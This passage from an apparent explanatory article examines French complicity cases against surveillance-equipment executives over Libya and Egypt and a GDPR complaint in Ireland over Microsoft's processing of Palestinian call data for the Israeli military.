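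In May 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that the Libyan and Egyptian cases were ongoing and that the executives denied the charges. In French procedure, a charge at this stage means that judges have found serious or consistent evidence, not that they have ordered a trial.

French law makes these cases easier to bring than the suit against Cisco. In 2021 France's highest criminal court ruled, in a case about the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, that anyone who knowingly helps commit crimes against humanity can be an accomplice without sharing the perpetrators' aims, even if the motive is commercial. The same reasoning probably applies to torture. If so, the dispute would be about what the executives knew about Libya and Egypt and how much the equipment contributed to particular arrests. After the 2022 ruling, FIDH said that companies could no longer hide behind "alleged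 ignorance", but that claim was premature without a trial.

The main weakness is the delay. Fifteen years after the first complaint, and long after Gaddafi's government fell, no court has ruled on the executives' guilt. A vendor deciding whether to sell to a similar government might reasonably worry more about the publicity than about a conviction.

### Complaints over the Palestinian call archive

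A data protection case requires proof only that a company handled personal data unlawfully. Nobody has to prove torture or any other international crime, which is the hardest part of a complicity case. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft over its processing of Palestinians' data for the Israeli military. Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the Irish regulator normally leads on complaints about the company, even when the servers are in the Netherlands. The commission said at the time that it was assessing the complaint, a step that comes before any formal inquiry.

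Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a controller decides why and how to use data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Microsoft would probably argue that it was only the processor and that the Israeli military was the controller. A processor has fewer duties, though it must keep records, protect the data and warn its customer about instructions it believes are unlawful. The regulation exempts EU countries' own national security work, but this probably doesn't help a company working for a foreign army.

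A regulator can order a company to stop processing data and fine a processor up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. The limit is 4% for breaches of the regulation's basic principles. Microsoft's revenue was about 282 billion dollars in the year to June 2025, so a 2% fine would be around 5.6 billion dollars.

Fines go to the state, so callers who want compensation would have to sue. They would need to show that the archive contained their calls, that they suffered harm, and that Microsoft breached its own duties. Asking Microsoft for a copy of the recordings would probably not help, because a processor generally refers such requests to the controller, here the Israeli military.
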